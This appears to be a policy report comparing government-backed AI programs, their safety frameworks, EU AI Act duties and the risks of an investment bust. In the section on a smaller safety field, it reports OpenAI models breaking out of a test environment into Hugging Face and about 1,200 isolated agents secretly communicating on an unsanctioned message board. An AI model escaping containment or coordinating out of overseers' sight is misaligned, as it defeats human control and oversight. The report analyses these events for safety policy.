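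An engineer at the Swiss AI company Artificialy told Ibrahim that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and audio and reasons better, but a Zurich agency that tested it found that it strayed from its sources more than commercial models did. Apertus is better at translation, and the canton of Ticino uses it for official documents. One of the project's leaders, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

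The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027 and could probably do so during a bust, because the chips are already running and no private investor has to approve the budget. Later versions would need new chips from foreign suppliers. CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, similarly explains in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) why a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

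### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is holding a contest to build a national AI model. The ministry supplies teams of companies with AI chips, tests their models and eliminates teams in rounds. On August 18, 2026, it sent teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage into the third round. It dropped another start-up, Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round. The ministry will choose two winners early in 2027, as 박 reports in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출* (2026).

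Motif lost even though its model had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Motif 3 scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, with another 15 for a second benchmark, 35 for experts' ratings and 25 for users' ratings. If the ministry converted the index scores proportionally, Motif's 10-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points in the contest. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in users' ratings.

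The ministry called Motif's technology world-class but its model less practical. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, and the ministry promised a decision within 15 days. Some critics suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorization.

Motif was closer to the frontier than most of the developers examined so far. In August its model was only six points behind China's GLM-5.2 on the index and probably well ahead of Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon. Its score can't be compared with Mistral Large 4's, which comes from a newer version of the index. This suggests that a government choosing a practical national model may drop the developer with the best chance of catching up.

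The three remaining teams will each receive chip time worth about 40 billion won over six months, or 120 billion won (about $80 million) in all, according to a briefing transcribed in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026). Officials mentioned about 1,000 chips but didn't make clear whether that was per team or in total. The price suggests it was per team, because 40 billion won would rent 1,000 chips for six months at about $6 per chip per hour, whereas sharing 1,000 chips among the three teams would imply an implausible $19. With 1,000 chips, each team would have about a quarter as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

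The companies presumably pay for their own researchers and any computing beyond this. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and that LG says it must build much larger models to compete with the leaders. SK Telecom has phone subscribers and LG sells appliances, so both could keep paying through an AI bust if they wanted to, but Upstage would have more trouble. The ministry is discussing a new support scheme for a top-tier model, which might make up for lost private money, but it has not published a budget.

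### India's subsidized chips

The Indian government subsidizes AI chip rental for start-ups and researchers. Its IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. More than 38,000 chips are available at a subsidized rate of about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour.

By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models and approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 chips could supply those hours in about 10 days. The total, shared among 237 projects, is only about one and a half times what the larger version of Apertus needed. It may leave out chips that the government reserved for the 20 models, but it doesn't suggest a program aimed at building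 frontier models.

Sarvam, the best-known developer in the program, gets most of its money from private investors. The government plans to take 1% to 2% of the company in return for subsidized computing, as part of a $300 million funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, so private investors would supply more than 90% of the combined amount. The technology company HCLTech led the round, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026).

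Other Indian developers have much less private funding to lose. Sarvam raised $346 million of the $399 million invested in Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). A bust that stopped Sarvam from raising money would end most private funding in the field.

India's AI models are the cheapest in the world but also the weakest, according to the full headline of Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026). The article reports that only two of the 257 AI models on sale in August were Indian. In November, Sarvam announced that it would run other developers' open-weight models, including several from China, for its customers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the government should worry less about Sarvam's choice and more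 about the lack of a wider industry around it. If investors left, Sarvam would have even more reason to sell access to other companies' models, which costs far less than training its own.

Sales at home and lower chip rents might help Indian developers in a bust. The government may ask defense, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), and sales to those sectors would not depend on investors. Chip rents would fall, so the same subsidy would buy more computing hours. Sahdev already objects that more than 40% of the mission's budget goes to computing, which gets cheaper without government help, and would rather spend more on data in India's many languages. A glut of chips would strengthen that argument.

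### Canada's stake in Cohere

In October 2026 the Canadian government agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The other investors include Nvidia, the telecommunications company Bell and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Cohere says the funding round could reach C$7 billion (Potter, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, 2026), in which case private investors would provide about 77%.

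The government will pay in stages and monitor whether Cohere keeps its promises. By 2030 Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing there. The computing alone would cost more than the government's whole investment, so Cohere also needs private money or much higher sales. If a bust made Cohere miss these targets, the government would have to either withhold money when the company most needed it or pay a larger share of the cost.

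Paying more would be politically difficult, because the stake has already drawn criticism in Canada (Riehl, *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, 2026) and the shares would have lost value by then. Cohere might also look to Germany for help, since it announced in April that it would merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha (Karadeglija, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, 2026).

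Canada's other spending on computing is less exposed to a bust. Its 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, some of it for public supercomputers that researchers could still use if Cohere struggled.

### Britain's fund for start-ups

Britain spreads its money over many companies and doesn't back a national model. The government's £500 million venture fund, Sovereign AI, typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and can add up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. That is about a sixth of the GPU hours used to train the larger version of Apertus. In November 2026 the fund invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

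In June the government also announced £1.1 billion for AI hardware (Koopman, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*, 2026). Гордеев's *Великобритания вложит £750 млн в создание ИИ‑суперкомпьютера* (2026), published the same month, describes a £750 million public supercomputer, which may be part of the same funding. Britain already has a public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which uses the same chips as Alps but has about half as many (5,448).

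These machines would keep running in a bust, and the fund could buy shares cheaply. But the fund is too small to replace private investors for a company that wanted to train large models. Mistral's September funding round was about five times the size of the whole British fund. Britain's strongest AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet and depends on its money.

### Japan's national company

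Japan has made the largest commitment of the six. Its industry ministry will give a group led by SoftBank up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, as Chen reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). The first 387 billion yen ($2.4 billion) is for the fiscal year ending in March 2027, and the rest depends on progress. The EU and its member states plan to spend about as much on the entire first phase of their gigafactories.

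The money goes to Noetra, a company that SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and 40 others set up in July 2026. The government plans to pay for about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which Noetra would have running in Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026). That is twice as many chips as Mistral plans for its site near Paris, and the Rubin chips are a generation newer.

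Noetra wants to use data from Japanese factories to train AI that can control robots and vehicles, rather than build the best chatbot. Its first model is due by March 2027. The Japanese government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Noetra might therefore become a leader in robotics while its general-purpose models stay well behind the best.

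SoftBank is the Noetra owner most exposed to a bust, because it has invested heavily in OpenAI and would lose money just as Noetra needed support. Honda and Sony earn most of their income outside AI, but they might still cut research in a recession. Noetra also needs its owners' engineers and factory data, which the government couldn't easily buy.

### How the six programs compare

The table shows money that governments have promised, much of which they have yet to spend. The dollar amounts are approximate.

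| Country | Public money | Compute | Best model | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Chip time worth perhaps $20–30 million, plus research funding | Alps, with 10,752 chips shared among many projects | Apertus 1.5 | Small |
| South Korea | $80 million of chip time for the current round | Probably 3,000 chips for six months | Motif 3, since eliminated | Unknown, probably large |
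| India | $1.1 billion over five years | More than 38,000 chips at subsidized rents | Sarvam 105B | More than 90% in Sarvam's latest round |
| Canada | $1.1 billion for Cohere, $1.4 billion for computing | At least C$1.7 billion more from Cohere by 2030 | Cohere's Command models | About 77% of Cohere's round |
| Britain | $2.1–3.1 billion, depending on overlap | Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer and up to 1 million GPU hours per company | No national model | Varies by company |
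| Japan | Up to $6.2 billion over five years | 27,500 chips planned by 2028 | None yet | Unknown |

Programs that use public machines and publicly paid researchers should survive a bust, but they tend to be small. Larger programs usually rely more on private partners. Switzerland, India and Canada fit this pattern. South Korea doesn't quite, because its public budget is small but it relies on companies to do the work. A public institution can also be ambitious if its government is rich enough. Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university trained K2 Horizon, which has more than five times as many parameters as Apertus.

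Japan is the clearest exception. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per chip for its Paris site, and at that rate Noetra's 27,500 chips would cost $1.7 billion. Even if they cost twice as much, the government's $6.2 billion would cover them and leave almost half for electricity, buildings and salaries. Noetra could probably lose several of its 44 owners and still train a large model if the ministry kept paying and enough engineers stayed.

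A program's chances in a bust also depend on who its private partners are, as well as how much it relies on them, because some partners have little to do with the AI boom. Schwarz Group could keep investing in Cohere with income from supermarkets, and SK Telecom could support its model with income from phone subscriptions. Nvidia and SoftBank are much more exposed. South Korea's larger companies may therefore be safer partners than the venture investors on whom British start-ups depend.

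Even if every program survived, the six countries would gain little share of frontier AI. They have promised a total of $12 billion to $13 billion, less than 2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. If the governments spread the money evenly over five years, at about $2.5 billion a year, an 80% fall in those companies' spending would raise the governments' share of the combined total from 0.3% to 1.7%. Japan would provide about half of the government money, and most of it would go toward AI for robots and factories.

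## What state-backed developers do about safety

G42 is the only Gulf developer known to have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Mistral promised one in 2024 and missed the deadline, but it probably now faces stricter legal requirements in the EU than G42 does in the Gulf. Much less is known about safety practices at the Technology Innovation Institute, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and Humain. The lack of public evidence gives outsiders little reason to trust them, though it doesn't show that they are careless.

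### Who made promises in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organizations signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI. The UK government's list of signatories includes G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the limits it had set (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

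Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included G42 but not Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute, neither of which seems to have published one since. The table also includes Cohere, in which Canada is buying shares. The rating in the last column covers only developers that have a framework.

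| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | – |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | No | No | – |
| Humain | No | No | – |

Humain could not have signed, because the Public Investment Fund launched it a year after the summit. The university probably could have, since it already existed and the organizers accepted another research institution, the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute might argue that its promise has lapsed, because the commitments concern models that match the most advanced ones and it now builds small models. Mistral would struggle to make that argument, because it advertises Large 4 as the best open model in the West.

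### How G42's framework works

G42 announced its framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It wrote the framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

Under its policy, G42 monitors whether its models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it may later add autonomous operation and manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also monitor whether their models could speed up AI research, but G42 does not. This omission matters little while G42's models are far from the frontier, but it would matter more if the company used cheap chips to catch up.

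G42 sets a threshold for each dangerous capability. A model crosses the biology threshold if it would enable someone with only introductory knowledge to develop a biological weapon, or if it would help design a much more destructive one. G42 defines the thresholds in words rather than test scores, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model.

G42 promises to test its models throughout their development and use. According to METR, G42 also intends to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Otherwise a model could appear harmless only because testers had prompted it badly or given it poor tools.

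A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. G42 has four levels of protection against misuse and another four against theft of the model's weights.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant risk, so G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filters on prompts, detection of unusual behavior | Access controls and simulated attacks |
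| 3 | Testing by people who try to break the safeguards, and gradual release | Encryption, and access only with several parties' approval |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

G42's summary is least specific about the top level, even though that level covers the most dangerous models. G42 also sets conditions for halting a model's deployment or development, which not every company does. Its framework is one of only six that contain all nine common elements METR looked for, from thresholds to accountability.

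G42 has a governance board that oversees compliance and responds to incidents. When G42 announced it, the members were the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, general counsel and head of technology risk. All four work for G42, so none is independent. The company also promised internal audits, an annual outside review and a public transparency report.

G42 planned to set up the board and basic security within six months, then expand monitoring and testing over the next six. Counting from February 2025, the full system should have been running by February 2026. The first annual report should also have appeared by now, but it is unclear whether it has. G42's summary doesn't name any model that the company has assessed, so outsiders can't tell whether Jais 2, which its subsidiary Inception helped build, went through the process.

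G42 may not have revised the framework either. METR's December 2025 list gives version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for G42's.

The framework covers G42's own models, which will probably account for little of the computing in its largest data center, Stargate UAE. OpenAI has the right to use that data center and would apply its own safety policy to the models it runs there. G42 would still have to help protect those models from theft, and US export licenses impose security conditions on its chips.

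### How good the framework is

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve published policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more points than phrases such as "may consider", and the four groups of criteria counted equally toward the total.

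| Group of criteria | G42 | Cohere | Anthropic | Median of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 18% | 5% | 21% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 12% | 41% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 8% | 34% | 18% |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It owes that position to its governance scores. Without them, its average would be just under 20%, and it would fall to fifth. Every company scored low, partly because nuclear plants and airlines have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that combined the best practices already found in the twelve policies would score 54%, so G42 could more than double its score by copying its peers.

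SaferAI helped write the policy it then scored, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so this rating is less independent than it looks. The same is true of METR's count of common elements. Both may have judged the policy fairly, but a company is likely to score well with an evaluator that helped design its policy.

The rating also measures promises, not behavior. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. G42's third place therefore doesn't show that it handles risk better than Google DeepMind. An outside audit could show how well G42 keeps its promises, and G42 promised to arrange one every year.

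Cohere ranks last partly because it defines risk more narrowly. Its framework focuses on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Cohere leaves out AI that acts or copies itself without human control, arguing that research on whether this could cause real harm is still immature. That may be reasonable for a company selling office software, but it would be a weak policy for a developer that Canada wanted to bring to the frontier.

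### What Mistral publishes

Mistral has several safety policies, but they are spread across its products and its legal site. The company can suspend or close the accounts of people who violate its *Usage Policy*, but this doesn't work against people who download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, because they have no account to close.

Mistral also gives away a safety filter. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language and can run on a single modest graphics card. A bank or hospital could use it to monitor a Mistral model at little cost, but people who wanted harmful answers would leave it off.

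Outsiders can't check some of Mistral's other promises. For instance, the company has committed to keeping child sexual abuse material out of its training data. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, because the company doesn't discuss its datasets. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI has gone further by promising to publish the data behind K2 Horizon.

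Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 more carefully than one might expect from a company without a public framework. It first offered the model only through its own servers, where it could monitor use and withdraw access. According to Mistral, security companies, selected partners and state authorities meanwhile tested a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. This testing is useful because it shows what the model could do for someone who had removed its filters. Mistral released the weights about three weeks after the initial launch.

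It is unclear which authorities took part or what they found. Mistral has published praise from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested how well the model finds flaws in code but not whether criminals could misuse it.

Mistral has published one result on misuse. In its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral says this is the highest rate it has measured among open models. The requests came from three public collections, so a developer could have trained on similar ones. The figure also applies only to the model as released, and a skilled user can download the weights and retrain the model to refuse less.

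The table shows what is publicly known about the main recent releases. "None known" doesn't mean that the developer did no testing.

| Release | Report on dangerous capabilities | Outside safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Refusal rates for cyber requests; no full report known | Security companies, partners and state authorities |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | None known | None known |
| Mistral Large 3 | Technical documentation and general risk material | None known |
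| K2 Horizon, Jais 2, Falcon-H1R, ALLaM | None known | None known |

The Large 3 entry relies on a report by Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, that Mistral supplied technical documents for the model and had material on risk in an online governance hub. Outsiders could fill the gap for K2 Horizon and other models with downloadable weights, because a university or safety institute can test them without the developer's permission. Thorough testing is harder with a closed model.

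### How the models behaved in tests

The worst published result concerns two older Mistral models that can process images as well as text. In May 2025, a US AI security company found that they readily produced harmful material about child sexual exploitation and gave unsafe answers about chemical weapons (Davies, 2025). A Euronews headline said the models were 60 times more prone than rival models to generate child sexual exploitation content (Euronews, 2025).

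Such a ratio can exaggerate a difference if the rivals almost never failed, and the testing company had a commercial interest in finding problems. Even so, the results are evidence of weak safeguards, not just a lack of evidence for strong ones. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, would examine the findings and was working with Thorn, an organization that fights child sexual abuse.

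Mistral Large 24.11 did much better on another test, which covers hazards such as privacy violations, sexual content and bad medical advice. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, rated the model "Very Good" in French. The two results are compatible because they involve different models, and MLCommons tested Mistral's with an additional moderation filter. MLCommons warns that a good score shows only that its test found no critical weakness.

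Both results are too old to establish how Large 4 behaves. Mistral's own refusal figures suggest it has improved on cyber requests, but they don't cover child safety or chemical weapons.

### What EU law requires of Mistral

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the level depends mainly on how much computation the developer used for training. Above 10²³ operations, a developer must meet transparency requirements and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and the developer must also assess and reduce those risks and keep the model secure.

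Mistral Large 4 is probably over the higher threshold. Its training run used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the threshold. That estimate, explained earlier, assumes the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. The total would fall below the threshold only if they averaged less than 20%.

A model's size offers another way to check whether its training reached 10²⁵ operations. For each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word, training takes about six operations per active parameter. The table shows how many tokens each developer would have needed to reach 10²⁵ operations. Developers of recent large open-weight models have typically used between 15 and 40 trillion tokens.

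| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 | 70 billion | 24 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
| ALLaM | 34 billion | 49 trillion |
| K2 Horizon | 23 billion | 72 trillion |
| Falcon-H1R | 7 billion | 238 trillion |

By this method, Large 4 could be above or below the threshold, while K2 Horizon and Falcon-H1R are almost certainly below it. Jais 2 could reach the threshold with less text than Large 4 because it uses all its parameters at once, but a developer with a smaller budget may well have used less text. Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk, which is plausible. Mistral's 3,000 chips would have needed about three months to reach the threshold. It is unclear how the company classifies Large 4.

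A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can contest the label by showing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. Mistral could point to Large 4's weak science scores, but it would have trouble explaining away the cybersecurity results, which it advertises as among the best in the world.

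### The Code of Practice

The law doesn't specify what companies must do to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the EU arranged for independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is the standard way to show that they comply with the law, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Mistral signed in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in the Europe Alternatives software directory.

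If Large 4 poses systemic risk, the Code requires Mistral to have the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The framework must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Before releasing a model, Mistral must identify how the model could cause large-scale harm, test for that and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents.

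Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In early 2025, the lack of a public framework showed that Mistral had broken a promise, but since the EU duties began, Mistral may have written a framework that the public has never seen.

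Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often have to use the most advanced assessment methods, but they may use simpler ones if those can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer well behind the leaders could therefore save time and money on testing, as long as it had good evidence that its model posed no such risk.

### Enforcement and delays

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Withdrawal would do little to stop people from using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

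Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's annualized revenue was $400 million in February 2026, and 3% of that is $12 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 0.5% of what it raised in September. The reputational damage would probably cost Mistral more, since it markets itself to governments and banks as the trustworthy European choice.

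The best-known delay to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, covers the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The proposal did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models. In May 2026 the Commission was still publishing draft guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

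Those developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. Mistral lists Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, as a version of Medium 3.0, which came out in May 2025. The European Commission says that different stages of a model's development don't make it a different model. Mistral might therefore argue that the 2027 deadline applies to Medium 3.5, although the argument would be weak if the company had trained the newer version largely from scratch.

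The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but in practice it requires little of Gulf developers. Developers of free, open-source models can skip much of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, and most of the Gulf's models are probably below that threshold. If Abu Dhabi trained a much larger model on its new chips, it would face the full duties as soon as it offered that model in the EU.

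### Rules and safety bodies in the Gulf

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a law that makes developers test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Both have laws on data protection and cybercrime that apply to AI as they do to other software. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published voluntary ethics principles. If G42 ignored its framework, it would break a public promise but probably not Emirati law.

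The same people tend to promote AI and write its rules. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, which sets the emirate's policy. The Saudi authority that published the ethics principles also started ALLaM. A government that owns a developer can order it to be careful without passing a law, which might speed up safety decisions. But no independent official could object if the owners preferred to release a risky model.

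Developers in Europe face more outside scrutiny. The AI Office has a legal right to examine models, and France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in early 2025. The EU, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not. No public body in the Gulf is known to test models for dangerous capabilities, though governments there could arrange private access to their own companies' models.

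### Whether weaker models need fewer safeguards

The best defense of these developers is that their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. If a leading lab has already released a more capable model without disaster, a less capable one should be safe with simpler precautions. Small teams could then spend their money on research instead of expensive tests.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* turns this argument into a policy that such developers could adopt. It treats a model's catastrophic risk as low enough for release if the model meets three conditions. It must be less capable overall than the leading models of a chosen date, such as early 2024. It must score well below those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities. And the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

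The argument works for some Gulf models but not for the strongest. A small Arabic model could easily meet these conditions. But K2 Horizon scored 87.3% on graduate-level science questions in 2026, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models of early 2024, scored about 50% on the same test. The test doesn't measure the ability to make a weapon, but the gap is too large for the university to rely on a 2024 standard.

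A developer could choose a later date, but the leading labs had strengthened their precautions by then. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out the model giving dangerous help. OpenAI took a similar step that July. K2 Horizon matches the leading models of a few months later on a test of expert knowledge, but it is much weaker in areas such as research-level physics. It may therefore still be harmless in biology, but the university would need to test for that specifically.

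Large 4 is the clearest problem because its abilities are uneven. It trails the frontier in coding and science, but Mistral ranks it among the top five models for cybersecurity. A rule based on average capability would therefore allow lighter testing in cybersecurity, the one area where the model is close to the best.

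## Whether a shift toward state-backed developers would raise or lower risk

A shift toward Gulf developers would probably raise risk, mainly because their owners also run the state and no independent body could object to a dangerous release. A shift toward European developers could raise or lower it. The EU has binding rules for advanced models, but Europe's leading developer publishes the weights of its best models. While Gulf and European developers remain well behind the frontier, neither shift would matter much, and the bust would affect risk mostly by changing the pace of the leading labs and the state of safety research.

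### Slower progress and a smaller safety field

A bust would give researchers and governments more time to prepare for advanced AI. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* calls this the biggest benefit of a bust, assuming that a bubble would mean language models don't lead to human-level AI. If investors had instead overpaid for models that kept improving, the delay would be shorter.

A commenter on that post projected that the best models of 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as those on sale when he wrote. He thought a bubble might cut that to a third, still an increase of roughly 70 to 130 times. Leicht also expects progress to continue through a crash.

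State-backed developers would offset little of the slowdown. If private spending fell by 80% from $740 billion a year, the loss would be $592 billion. If Gulf and European programs doubled the $30 billion assumed earlier, the extra $30 billion would replace only 5% of that loss.

The extra time would help only if people used it, and a bust could shrink the field of AI safety. According to the same post, funders would move on and young researchers would lose interest. Some donors also hold shares in AI companies, so they would have less to give. Leicht worries that experts who warned about rapid progress would look wrong, and that officials would then dismiss their advice along with the hype.

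Some campaigners hope that labs short of money after a crash would lose their political influence, and that governments could finally restrict them. Leicht agrees that a crash would make populist measures against AI more attractive. But a government that believed AI had failed would have little reason to write careful rules for very capable models.

The time gained from a bust would outweigh the safety research lost if capability progress slowed by a larger proportion than safety research fell. For example, if a bust halved the pace of progress and cut safety research by a third, there would be a third more safety research for each step forward in capability than before. If it cut safety research by 60%, there would be a fifth less.

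Private labs also hold much of the practical knowledge about testing and controlling advanced models. A lab short of cash might keep the teams that bring in revenue and cut those that prepare for rare disasters. State-backed developers could hire some of these people, but would have to compete for them with the surviving American labs.

Published methods spread more easily than experienced staff. G42 wrote its framework with outside help, and any developer can copy the tests and safeguards that other labs have described. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that any organization can also practice containment on its own machines, which means keeping a model away from systems it shouldn't reach. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had disabled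 safeguards and failed to isolate the environment.

METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. If OpenAI could miss that, a smaller lab could too. For now, the smaller lab's best protection would be that its models were less able to break out.

### The Gulf: state power and outside control

Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to The Straits Times. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that countries could use chips meant for civilian use to start military programs or strengthen authoritarian rule. Abu Dhabi and Dubai already have large surveillance camera networks, Falcon Eye and Oyoon.

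Surveillance doesn't require a frontier model, though, and the UAE could improve these networks with rented American AI or a free model. The greater change would be that no outside company could refuse police or military use of a model that G42 had trained itself. OpenAI or Microsoft can refuse such uses of its models, even if it doesn't always do so.

Governments outside the Gulf also combine commercial and military AI. Bego's paper for Chatham House (2026) describes governments in general moving closer to their domestic technology companies as they pursue sovereign AI. France's armed forces are a customer of Mistral. But French courts, journalists and members of parliament can expose an abuse and force a change, which is much harder to do in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

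A patient state owner might feel less pressure to release a model before it was safe, but the evidence for this is poor so far. Abu Dhabi's AI university doesn't depend on selling its models, yet it released K2 Horizon with no known report on dangerous capabilities. Humain has loans to repay and wants to sell shares by 2029, so it faces much the same pressure as a private company.

The United States could use its control of chips to impose some of the rules that Gulf governments lack. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could become models for responsible AI development if Washington keeps its leverage. A proposal in the defense publication War on the Rocks would require Gulf partners to keep model weights in secure hardware, track the chips and the work running on them, and meet human rights standards, with automatic penalties for violations.

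These proposals would have to be enforced, and the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, backed a request to raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 budget from $171 million to $303 million. Even a well-funded bureau might leave a gap, because most of the proposals are meant to prevent theft and smuggling. G42, for example, could fully secure a model's weights without ever checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

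Washington could add safety tests to its license conditions, though it would have less leverage in a bust. This is the only proposed check on Gulf developers that doesn't depend on their owners' goodwill.

### Theft and attack

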